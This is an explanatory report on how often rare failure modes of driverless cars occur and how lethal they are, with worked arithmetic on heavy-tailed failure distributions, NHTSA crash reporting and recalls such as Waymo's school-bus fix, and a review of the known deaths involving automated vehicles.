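# Rare autonomous vehicle failures, their share of deaths, and whether fixes after deployment contain them

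## What is a rare failure, and what does a recall do about it?

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does all of a car's driving within set conditions and does not rely on a human to take over. Taxis with these systems now carry passengers in several American cities. Some of their failures occur only once in many millions of miles, so a test programme may miss them. When such a failure is discovered, the company behind the system usually changes the software, and in the United States it may also file a recall. It is hard to say how many deaths rare failures cause, how long they go undetected, or how well the fixes work.

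### Driverless cars and driver assistance

Driver assistance is a different and much more widespread technology. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes while a human must supervise. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), separates the two technologies using the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of automation. At Level 2, according to NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the human "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". At Level 4, which includes the driverless taxis, the system needs no human on standby as long as it stays within its limits, and anyone in the car is a passenger. At Level 3, the car drives itself but may prompt the human to take back control. NHTSA counts Level 3 as an automated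 driving system (ADS), so its ADS category is somewhat wider than the fully driverless cars covered here.

When a driver-assistance system misses a stopped truck, an attentive driver can still brake, so a death usually takes lapses by both the software and the driver. In a driverless car, no one is at the wheel to correct the software's mistake, though other road users may still get out of the way. Crash statistics don't always separate driver assistance from driverless cars. NHTSA warns that under earlier versions of its reporting rules, some companies reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems (ADS), and vice versa. The agency's definition of ADS also includes prototypes with a safety driver at the wheel.

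### Measuring a failure

A failure mode is a particular way of going wrong, with a common cause and a recognisable trigger. In autumn 2025 some cars belonging to Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped for school buses and then set off again while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and moved it clear. These incidents are one failure mode because a stopped school bus triggered them all and they had the same cause, a rule about not blocking priority vehicles that was applied in the wrong situation.

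The occurrence rate, λ, is how often a failure mode happens per mile driven. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the school-bus fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimates that Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week at the time. That is roughly 15 million miles over the period, or one citation per 1.2 million miles. The true λ was probably higher, since a car can pass a stopped bus with no police officer or camera there to record it.

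A rate per mile also combines how often the triggering situation comes up with how often the system gets it wrong. Most miles contain no stopped school bus, so a fault can look rare per mile even if the car mishandles a fair share of the stopped buses it meets. λ would rise if the fleet moved to streets with more school buses, even if the software stayed the same.

Lethality (q) is the expected number of deaths per occurrence. If a failure mode happens fifty times and one person dies, the estimate of q is 0.02. q can exceed 1 if a typical occurrence kills several people. For most modes, nobody knows q well. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, which is good evidence that q is far below 1 but only weak evidence that it is zero. Multiplying λ by q gives the deaths per mile that one mode causes.

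The fatality share of a class of failure modes is the fraction of deaths it causes, out of all deaths in crashes involving the vehicles. Other road statistics use similar shares. Cyclists, for instance, made up about 3 per cent of American road deaths in 2025, with 1,148 deaths (Claims Journal, *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026*, 2026) out of 36,640 (NHTSA, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). For a driverless fleet, the denominator includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars, even that of a speeding motorist who runs into the back of one at a red light. If twenty people had died in such crashes and rare software failures had caused five of the deaths, the fatality share of those failures would be 25 per cent. A high share need not mean many deaths. If a fleet eliminated most ordinary crashes, the share of deaths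 caused by rare failures would rise even if their number stayed the same.

### Two meanings of "rare"

The claim that driverless cars rarely fail can mean that each failure mode is rare or that failures are rare in total. Either can be true without the other.

Suppose a system has 1,000 failure modes, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles, and its fleet drives 4 million miles a week. Each mode will occur about twice a year, but the fleet will have about 40 failures a week, nearly all of different kinds. If the system had only five such modes, the fleet would have a failure about every five weeks.

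Removing one failure mode out of five cuts failures by a fifth, while removing one out of a thousand makes no detectable difference. A recall normally addresses one mode or a few related ones, so the number of modes matters as much as the overall failure rate. A latent failure mode is one that is present in cars on the road but that nobody has recognised yet, and no recall can address it until somebody does.

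### How much driving there is

The usual benchmark is the death rate under human driving. The 36,640 deaths in 2025 equal 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, or one per 91 million miles, the second-lowest yearly rate on record after 2014. The death count is a projection that NHTSA will revise slightly. It includes pedestrians, cyclists and vehicle occupants who die within 30 days of the crash.

NHTSA's latest official release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (10 November 2026), estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. The second half of the year is usually deadlier (the 2025 rate was 1.05 at the halfway point and 1.10 for the full year), so the full-year figure is safer to use. It is still a rough benchmark for city taxis, because state rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, and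 nearly a third of the nation's miles are rural.

Americans drove 3.32 trillion miles in 2025, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026), and 3.34 trillion in the twelve months to June 2026. Waymo, which has the largest driverless fleet in the United States, reports its exposure (miles driven, the denominator of every rate) in "rider-only miles", which are miles with no human driver in the car. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, which is as far as the whole country drives in about three quarters of an hour.

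The fleet is growing fast, though. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a post from June, reports that the fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, about double NHTSA's estimate from the previous October. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that the company wants to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in fourteen months. As the fleet drives more miles, a failure mode with the same λ occurs more often. One that occurs once per 100 million miles would occur about twice a year in a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, and about 33,000 times a year if every vehicle in the country ran the same software.

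### From crash report to recall

NHTSA learns of driverless crashes through its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The current version runs for three years from April 2025. Companies must report a crash if the automated system was running at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. They have five days from learning of the crash if somebody died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an air bag opened. For an automated driving system (ADS), the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report, generally if the damage exceeds $1,000. A car that causes a crash without touching anyone still counts as involved. Companies that fail to report face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

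The order covers only crashes, so it misses rare failures that don't cause one. If a car drives past a stopped school bus and hits nobody, the company doesn't have to report it. NHTSA can still investigate, but it has to learn of the incident some other way. Companies may also ask the agency to keep parts of a crash's written narrative confidential, and the narrative is what an outsider would most need in order to see that two crashes had the same cause.

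The next step is a defect investigation. It often begins with a preliminary evaluation, and a deeper engineering analysis may follow. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives targets of eight months for the evaluation and 18 months for the analysis. An investigation can start with little evidence. The agency opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025 based on a single media report from Atlanta, with no crash or injury. NHTSA wrote that, given how many miles the fleet was driving, "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high". This applies the λ reasoning in reverse, inferring from one known incident that a fleet covering millions of miles a week has probably done the same thing more than once.

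In law, a recall is a filing in which the maker declares a safety defect and its remedy, and the car need not leave the road. Federal law requires manufacturers to notify NHTSA of defects that involve an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. Makers start many recalls themselves, while others follow an investigation or, NHTSA notes, a court order. The filing is called a Part 573 report, after the section of the federal regulations that requires it. It states how many vehicles the defect may affect and what percentage of them have it, describes the fault and the danger, and gives a chronology of how the maker found out. The percentage can be small when the defect is a badly made part, because only some of the parts left the factory faulty, but a software fault is present in every car running the faulty version. Waymo's school-bus filing, for example, lists 3,067 vehicles and says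 100 per cent of them have the defect.

The remedy is the change meant to remove the defect, and for an ADS it is often a software update. While writing and testing the update, the maker may use an interim remedy, often a limit on where or when the cars drive, such as keeping them off freeways or out of heavy rain. Such a limit leaves the fault in place but keeps the cars away from the situation that triggers it. It lowers λ right away but reduces the service, and it works only as well as the operator can predict where the trigger will occur.

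NHTSA can later investigate whether the remedy worked by opening a recall query. Stout's *Q & A about Q’s*, a consultancy's analysis of recall data, says these investigations are opened because the remedy appears inadequate or the recall seems too narrow. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported a recall query into an update to Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, for more than two million cars, after at least 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. When NHTSA tested the update with the car's camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings to the driver began.

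### Who has to install the fix

A recall remedy works only once it is installed, and a driverless fleet has an advantage in installing it quickly. Waymo owned all 3,067 vehicles in the school-bus recall and updated them between 5 and 17 November 2025. The update took twelve days partly because the company chose to release it in stages. Every vehicle had the update by the time Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, and NHTSA's form records that there were no owners to notify.

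A recall of privately owned cars depends on the owners as well as the maker. The maker has to find the current owners and write to them, and the owners have to read the letter and, for a mechanical repair, bring the car in. An over-the-air update spares them the trip, but the car still needs a connection and hardware that can run the new software, and the owner may have to agree to the installation. Enough owners leave recall repairs undone that Congress, in a 2021 law, told NHTSA to study how recall notices could reach people more effectively and motivate them to complete the repair.

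Owning the fleet shortens only the time it takes to install a finished fix. The company still has to notice the failure, work out its cause and write a change that works. A software update can also bring a regression, a failure mode that the update introduces or brings back, to every car within days. The school-bus fault first appeared with a new software release.

### The dispute

One view is that rare failures matter little because they seldom happen, the company can patch each one across the whole fleet soon after it appears, and the cars do well overall in the meantime. Waymo counts 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The opposing view is that we can't tell from a good average what causes the remaining deaths. They may have a heavy tail, meaning that rare events together cause a large part of the total. Each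 failure mode may take tens of millions of miles to appear even once, and if the first clear sign of it is a fatal crash, the update comes too late to save the person who died. The two views differ largely on empirical questions: how λ and q vary across failure modes, how many miles pass before somebody recognises a mode, and how often a remedy holds.

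## What share of deaths can rare failures cause?

Each failure mode causes λ × q deaths per mile. Adding up that product over all of a system's modes gives D, the deaths per mile that its failures cause:

D = λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂ + λ₃q₃ + …

The rare modes' share is their part of this sum divided by the total. The total also includes deaths that the system did nothing to cause. If there are b of those per mile, then

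fatality share of rare modes = (sum of λq over the rare modes) ÷ (D + b)

The examples below set b to zero, which makes the share as high as it can be.

At least one company, the driverless truck developer Kodiak, makes a calculation of this kind. For each driving scenario, it estimates how often a truck meets the scenario, how likely a collision then is, and how severe the collision would be. Multiplying the three gives the deaths per mile from that scenario. Kodiak revises its estimates as it collects more data, but it can collect none on a scenario that its trucks have never met.

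### Ten common modes and 500 rare ones

Suppose a system has ten common failure modes. Each occurs once per million miles, and one occurrence in 2,000 kills one person. Together they cause 10 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/2,000 deaths per mile, or 0.5 per 100 million miles. The system also has 500 rare modes. Each occurs once per 10 billion miles, and one occurrence in ten kills one person. Together they cause 500 × 1/10,000,000,000 × 1/10 deaths per mile, which is also 0.5 per 100 million miles. The rare modes therefore cause half of the system's deaths, even though its total rate of 1.0 per 100 million miles is slightly below the 1.10 recorded on American roads in 2025.

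A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 2,080 common failures and about ten rare ones a year. Each group would cause roughly one death a year, though only one failure in 200 would be rare. Any particular rare failure mode would occur about once in 48 years, so nearly all of the ten rare failures in a given year would be new to the company.

The rare modes' share of deaths depends on how many there are and how lethal they are, as well as how often each occurs. If there were five rare modes instead of 500, they would cause 1 per cent of deaths. If there were 500 but they were only as lethal as the common ones, they would cause 0.5 per cent, and it would take 100,000 of them to cause as many deaths as the ten common modes.

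Now suppose that engineers remove nine tenths of the deaths from the common modes. Those deaths fall from 0.5 to 0.05 per 100 million miles, while deaths from the rare modes stay at 0.5. The total falls from 1.0 to 0.55, and the rare share rises to 91 per cent. The rare share can therefore rise while the cars become safer. But further work on the common modes can only bring the total down to 0.50, even if it eliminates them.

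One kind of death can also become a larger share of the total because it happens more often. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If pedestrians had been 10 of every 100 people killed, they would become 20 of every 50, and their share would rise from 10 to 40 per cent. Only the number of deaths per mile distinguishes this case from the one in which rare deaths stay constant.

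The sum also matters for how engineers judge a system before release. Each of the 500 rare modes causes 0.001 deaths per 100 million miles, about a thousandth of the human rate, so engineers who review hazards one at a time could well pass all 500. According to Koopman and Widen, car makers usually work this way. They follow ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics and software, and reduce each risk until none is unreasonable on its own. ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks, but UL 4600, a newer American standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends it.

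### When the rarest modes dominate

A real system's failure modes probably have rates spread over many orders of magnitude rather than falling into two groups. A simple way to describe such a spread is a power law, in which the number of modes with a rate close to λ is proportional to λ^(−a). As a increases, so does the number of rare modes for each common one.

The number of modes with rates between λ and λ + dλ is then Cλ^(−a)dλ, where C is a constant. If all modes have the same lethality q, those in this range cause qCλ^(1−a)dλ deaths per mile. Integrating from λ to 10λ gives the death rate per mile from one tenfold band of rates, which is proportional to λ^(2−a).

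At a = 2 that exponent is zero, so every band contributes equally. This is because each band has ten times as many modes as the next more common band, but each mode occurs a tenth as often. If a is below 2, the most common modes cause most of the deaths, and if a is above 2, the rarest do. The table gives results for a system whose modes occur between once per million miles and once per 100 billion miles.

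| Exponent a | Modes in a band, compared with the next more common band | Deaths in a band, compared with the next more common band | Share of deaths from modes rarer than once per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 times as many | 10% |
| 2.0 | 10 times as many | the same | 60% |
| 2.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as many | 97% |

As a rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the share of deaths that rare failures can cause grows from a small part to nearly all, so even a fairly good measurement of a could leave that share uncertain.

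At a = 2 and above, the sum grows without limit as it includes ever rarer modes. A real death rate is finite, so there must be a cut-off rate below which few or no modes exist. When a is above 2, the death rate depends largely on where that cut-off is. At a = 2.5, moving it from once per 100 billion miles to once per trillion roughly triples the death rate. Driving experience provides almost no evidence about modes that rare. A mode that occurs once per 100 billion miles had about a 1 in 370 chance of appearing in Waymo's 271 million rider-only miles.

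If rarer modes are also deadlier, with q varying as λ^(−c), the deaths in a band vary as λ^(2−a−c), and the rarest modes cause the most deaths once a + c exceeds 2. For example, if modes that are a hundred times rarer are ten times as lethal, c is 0.5, and a only has to exceed 1.5.

### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Koopman's 2018 paper "The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling" argues that rare failures are a problem for what he calls "drive/fail/fix", a way of developing driverless cars by driving until something goes wrong, repairing it and driving on. In his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he writes that a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety this way.

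Koopman (2018) compared two hypothetical systems in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop. Each system meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second has 100,000, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. After a billion miles of testing, the first system's developers have seen each surprise about ten times and, with luck, have fixed them all. The second system's developers have seen about 1 per cent of theirs, and fixing all of those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

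The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show which of the two systems real cars resemble. On the next slide, Koopman put a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution". The example also counts surprises without including how lethal they are, so it isn't enough on its own to estimate their share of deaths.

Later papers keep the condition. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) considers a developer who does 10 million miles of road tests and simulates 10 billion more from 100 million miles of recorded driving. Even if nothing goes wrong on the road, the recordings will have missed many of the events that each happen about once per 100 million miles. Together, such events can happen more often than that, which could overturn a claim that fatal crashes are at least 100 million miles apart. The paper adds that if the events that trigger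 failures have a heavy tail, finding enough of them before deployment may cost too much.

Koopman has since become more confident that the tail is heavy. In a recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he says that engineers should expect huge numbers of rare events on open roads, and that their combined risk is too large to ignore. He compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are 1 in 292 million, so someone who recorded the results of a million tickets would almost certainly miss the outcome that matters most to the players. The comparison illustrates high lethality well but a heavy tail less well, because the jackpot is a single kind of event and Koopman's argument depends on there being very many kinds.

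The essay also defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road. By that definition, every mistake not caused by faulty equipment involves an edge case, so edge cases would account for all the deaths that the driving software causes, whatever the value of a. Waymo's failure to stay stopped for school buses could count as an edge case, but the company received about one citation for it per 1.2 million miles, which makes it about as frequent as the common modes in the worked example. Evidence that edge cases cause most failures therefore doesn't show that failures with a low λ cause most of them.

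### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Henry Liu of the University of Michigan and Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University argue instead that rare events are hard to deal with because of how deep learning works. They write that the shape of the distribution is "not essential", so the curse would apply even to a system with only five rare modes.

Deep learning adjusts a network's parameters in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates the average gradient, or direction in which to change the parameters, over a batch of examples. Most driving examples contain nothing dangerous and provide little information about avoiding crashes. They still add random variation to the average, which can obscure the contribution of the few examples that matter.

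Liu and Feng prove a bound on the size of this effect. If a fraction p of the data is safety-critical, the variance of a gradient estimated from all the data is at least 1/p times the variance of one that uses only the contribution of the critical examples. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that individual gradients are about as large for ordinary examples as for critical ones. Liu and Feng say the second assumption holds approximately at the start of training, so the factor of a million is an idealised figure. They also report that standard corrections for unbalanced data work for ratios of up to about a thousand to one, while safety-critical tasks often exceed a million to one.

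Training only on the critical data would avoid the problem, but somebody has to identify those data first. Liu and Feng point out in their 2022 preprint of the same title that a collection of crashes would not be enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Even in a crash recording, only the last part may be critical.

The curse gets worse as a system improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. Engineers could therefore cut deaths from common modes by nine tenths while deaths from rare modes stay the same, as in the worked example. But we can't infer the rare modes' share of deaths from the curse, since a mode can be very hard to learn and still cause hardly any deaths. The 2022 paper on the curse is also out of date in describing automated cars as well below human drivers in safety, as Waymo now reports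 far fewer serious crashes than humans have. Despite the curse, learned systems have become good at handling the dangers they meet fairly often.

### Evidence on the exponent

The exponent a describes how failure rates vary across failure modes. Measuring it would require a large set of failures sorted by cause, but published studies mostly measure how often different situations occur or how far vehicles depart from expected behaviour.

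*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving into 175 classes according to what was on the road. The 15 most common classes contained 85,120 segments, or 75 per cent, and the other 160 contained the remaining 28,647. On average, a common class was about 32 times as frequent as a rare one, but there were about 11 times as many rare classes. If the two groups followed a power law, the exponent would be very roughly 1.7, which is below the threshold at which the rarest classes dominate. But the classification allows only a limited number of classes, which cuts off the tail, and a car may handle nearly all of the rare situations correctly.

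The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides situations into classes. Splitting one class into ten equal ones makes each ten times rarer without changing anything on the road. Failure modes have the same problem, but it is smaller if two failures count as the same mode whenever a single repair would fix both.

In *WOD-E2E*, Waymo researchers Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of the company's driving logs for "long-tail" scenarios, such as animals or furniture in the road, complicated construction zones and vehicles cutting in. Automated rules picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, or about one mile in every 3,000 searched. At that rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would cover more than a thousand such miles. These scenarios are tens of thousands of times more common than an event that occurs once per 100 million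 miles. Good results on this dataset would therefore show that a system can handle unusual driving, but would reveal little about the failure modes on which the exponent depends.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) also studied extreme behaviour, in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration and the likely spread around the prediction, then measured how often the real acceleration fell far outside that spread. A bell curve underestimated the frequency of accelerations more than five standard deviations from the prediction by a factor of about 71,000 on average, while a power law came close to the observed frequency. The data covered human drivers and automated vehicles, including Waymo's, although several of the "autonomous" datasets recorded adaptive cruise control, a driver-assistance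 function.

The finding is a good reason not to estimate dangerous behaviour by extending a bell curve from ordinary driving. It doesn't give us the exponent a, because one failure mode can produce many large deviations and a large deviation may be a sensible emergency stop. The deviations also weren't very rare. A standard bell curve puts about six observations in ten million beyond five standard deviations, and the observed rate was 71,000 times that, or about 4 per cent of all observations. The network may simply have predicted too narrow a spread.

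A company with good records could estimate the weight of the tail without knowing the exponent. Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method from 1953, divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of events. The result is roughly the probability that the next event will be of a kind never seen before. In Koopman's example, both systems would have about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles if nobody fixed anything. For the system with 100 possible kinds of surprise, almost none of the 1,000 would be the only one of its kind, so the estimate would be close to zero. For the system with 100,000 possible kinds, about 990 would be, so the estimate would be about 99 per cent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that a machine-learning system has met fewer than some minimum number of times.

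Another method puts an upper limit on the frequency of any single missing category. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many scenarios a developer must record to be confident of having seen every category above a chosen frequency. There could still be a heavy tail below that limit, made up of many categories that are each too rare to have appeared. Good–Turing estimation is more useful here because it estimates the combined frequency of these unseen categories, but it doesn't estimate how many people the failures in them will kill. Outsiders would also struggle to apply it to crash reports with confidential narratives.

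### Can one skill cover many rare situations?

A car that brakes for any solid object in its path doesn't need separate training for a sofa, a ladder and a cow. If skills like this are reliable, a very large number of rare situations may produce only a few failure modes. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) accepts that driving conditions have a long and possibly heavy tail, but notes that a rare case isn't necessarily difficult, even if the developers never saw it. Liu and Feng include better generalisation and reasoning among their remedies for the curse of rarity, and observe that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours.

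In the worked example, a skill that prevented all the deaths from 400 of the 500 rare modes would cut deaths from rare modes from 0.5 to 0.1 per 100 million miles, and their share of all deaths from 50 to 17 per cent. If the skill also cut deaths from the common modes by four fifths, the rare modes' share would stay at 50 per cent, but total deaths would fall from 1.0 to 0.2 per 100 million miles. General skills could therefore prevent many of the deaths from rare modes without reducing their share.

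Crashes by human drivers fall into a few broad types, which gives this view some support. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) found that nine groups of scenarios covered 94 per cent of fatal crashes and 89 per cent of all police-recorded crashes. But these groups describe what the vehicles were doing before the crash, so a single group could contain thousands of different software faults.

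The 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes Waymo reports is more direct evidence. Better driving in general explains a reduction that large more plausibly than a long series of separate repairs does. Some of the reduction must come simply from the software never being drunk or angry. But serious crashes are much more frequent than the rarest failures, so the figure can't show that the same skills prevent those too.

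Real failures suggest some limits to general skills. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit an articulated bus. Its sensors had detected the back half of the bus, but its tracking software ignored that half in favour of the front. Braking for any obstacle would have worked only if no other part of the software could discard the obstacle first. In another case, a robotaxi braked hard but still struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over to the side of the road. Pulling over is normally sensible after a crash, but here it dragged the pedestrian under the car and caused further injury.

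Koopman's essay adds that an edge case may be an unfamiliar combination of familiar things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is probably about to cross, and the car can go once they have crossed. A construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole wants the car to wait until the sign changes. The car has to recognise a person, a pole and a sign in both cases, and no general rule about obstacles will tell the two situations apart. Staying stopped would avoid a collision in either case, but a stationary car can cause other problems. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, and in many of them the cars obstructed its crews.

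Companies also use remote human assistants as a general fallback when the car's software has low confidence. An assistant has common sense and needs no training data for the particular situation. Koopman thinks robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without such help. It works only if the car detects that it needs help and the assistant has enough information, time and control to act, and makes the right decision. Understanding a complicated scene can take the assistant tens of seconds or more. Remote help can therefore remove many rare failure modes that develop slowly, such as confusion at a road closure, but it can do little about a pedestrian who appears two seconds before impact.

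### Are rare failures more lethal?

The worked example assumes that a rare failure kills somebody one time in ten, which is a demanding assumption. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* records 39,254 deaths and 6,180,241 police-reported crashes, or one death per 157 crashes. If every rare failure caused a crash, those crashes would be about 16 times as deadly as the average police-reported crash, and more if some failures caused no crash. If rare failures were only as deadly as the average police-reported crash, they would cause 6 per cent of deaths in the example instead of 50.

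Some less common types of human crash are deadlier. According to the National Safety Council's *Type of Crash*, three types accounted for 53 per cent of deaths in 2024 but no more than a quarter of all crashes, so they were at least three times as deadly per crash as the rest. But a very common type can be relatively mild. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) examined ten years of American crashes and found that crashes involving turning at a junction accounted for 27.3 per cent of vehicles in non-fatal crashes, compared with 13.3 per cent of those in fatal ones. On those figures, such a crash is about two fifths as likely to be fatal as other crashes.

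Differences of this size would increase rare failures' share of deaths, but they are much smaller than the 200-fold difference in lethality between the two groups in the example. They also come from broad categories of human crashes that each happen many thousands of times a year, so we can't use them to infer how lethality changes between software faults that occur once per million miles and those that occur once per 10 billion.

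There are reasons to expect some increase. Koopman notes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so a car may not slow down or ask for help, and would then hit whatever is in front of it at full speed. Liu and Feng point out that misidentifying an object can be dangerous when it happens in many camera frames in a row, though a single frame may do no harm. A long run of errors is much rarer than a single error, so in this case the rarer failure is also more lethal.

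On the other hand, many strange failures injure nobody. Koopman and Widen's examples include a robotaxi that got stuck in wet concrete, another that dragged emergency tape down a street, and groups of cars that stopped together and blocked traffic. Outsiders tend to hear about a rare failure because of a crash or a news story, so the known cases probably make rare failures look deadlier than they are. A company's logs would include more of the harmless ones and give a better estimate of q.

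## What do the deaths and serious injuries so far show?

Public records up to late 2026 show four deaths in crashes involving a car under automated driving. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and one person died in each of three crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in 2025 and 2026. Software errors contributed to the first death. No evidence has emerged that a system failure contributed to the other three. Four deaths are too few to reliably estimate the share that rare failures cause, so the dispute is largely about whether serious injuries, which are more common, are a fair guide to deaths.

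### The known deaths

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It was also not designed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone, which the NTSB gave as the probable cause.

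A system failure therefore contributed to this death, but the failure's trigger was not rare, since people cross roads away from crosswalks every day. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), names the crash as one of two that were enough to shut down a driverless programme. In the other, in 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian, who survived.

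The first death in a crash involving a car with nobody at the wheel happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. A fast-moving vehicle hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light and killed a passenger in one of them, according to Highways News' *San Francisco*. An empty Waymo was also in the line.

The second was also in Tempe, on 14 September 2025. Boing Boing (2025) relayed local reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo as it turned right and yielded to a pedestrian. Less than a second later another vehicle hit the motorcyclist, and its driver fled. Waymo told the regulator that its car had slowed to 8 mph. In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a Texas injury lawyer's review of the federal crash file, Reyes (2026) points out that a hit-and-run charge against the second driver does not explain the first impact. Abrupt braking by the Waymo could in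 principle have contributed, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

The third death was in Dallas on 7 August 2026. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reported that a man was crossing the road outside a crosswalk when an SUV hit him and pushed him into a Waymo travelling the other way. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the SUV was doing about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and threw the man about 30 feet. It also reports that Waymo said its empty car had detected him from 150 feet away and begun to slow in case he crossed its lane. The car was down to about 5 mph when he struck its left rear side. Police said nobody was at fault, and *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault* argues that a side contact at that speed is unlikely to have caused the fatal injuries. In the Cruise crash, another vehicle had also thrown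 a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path, but in Dallas the robotaxi stopped and stayed where it was.

The Waymo was empty in all three crashes, so everyone who died was outside it. The accounts of what the car did come largely from Waymo, and Reyes notes that a federal crash report does not establish who was at fault.

A fourth Waymo crash may belong on the list. On 16 November 2026, a speeding car hit a Waymo stopped at a junction in Phoenix and pushed it into another Waymo, leaving the speeding car's driver in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reported the injuries as life-threatening. Neither account gives the outcome.

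Other American operators have reported no deaths in the periods that researchers have checked. Teoh and colleagues found none in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Reyes found that the motorcyclist's death was the only one reported by any company from June 2025 to July 2026. That count covers Tesla's driverless service in Austin. These counts exclude deaths in cars using driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot.

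China's operators are much harder to assess. Apollo Go, one of the largest, said in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. But Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and quotes Berkeley researcher Steven Shladover saying that censors remove people's posts about such crashes. The lack of known deaths there is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

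### What three deaths can show

Waymo's published mileage runs to the end of June 2026 and totals 271.3 million miles. Two people had died by then, which is 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles. The 95 per cent interval, using the Poisson distribution for counts of rare events, is 0.09 to 2.7. Including the Dallas death means adding July and August, at about 4 million miles a week, which brings the distance to roughly 307 million miles. The rate for three deaths is then 0.98 per 100 million miles, with an interval of 0.20 to 2.9. The national rate for 2025, 1.10, is well inside both intervals, and so are half and double that rate.

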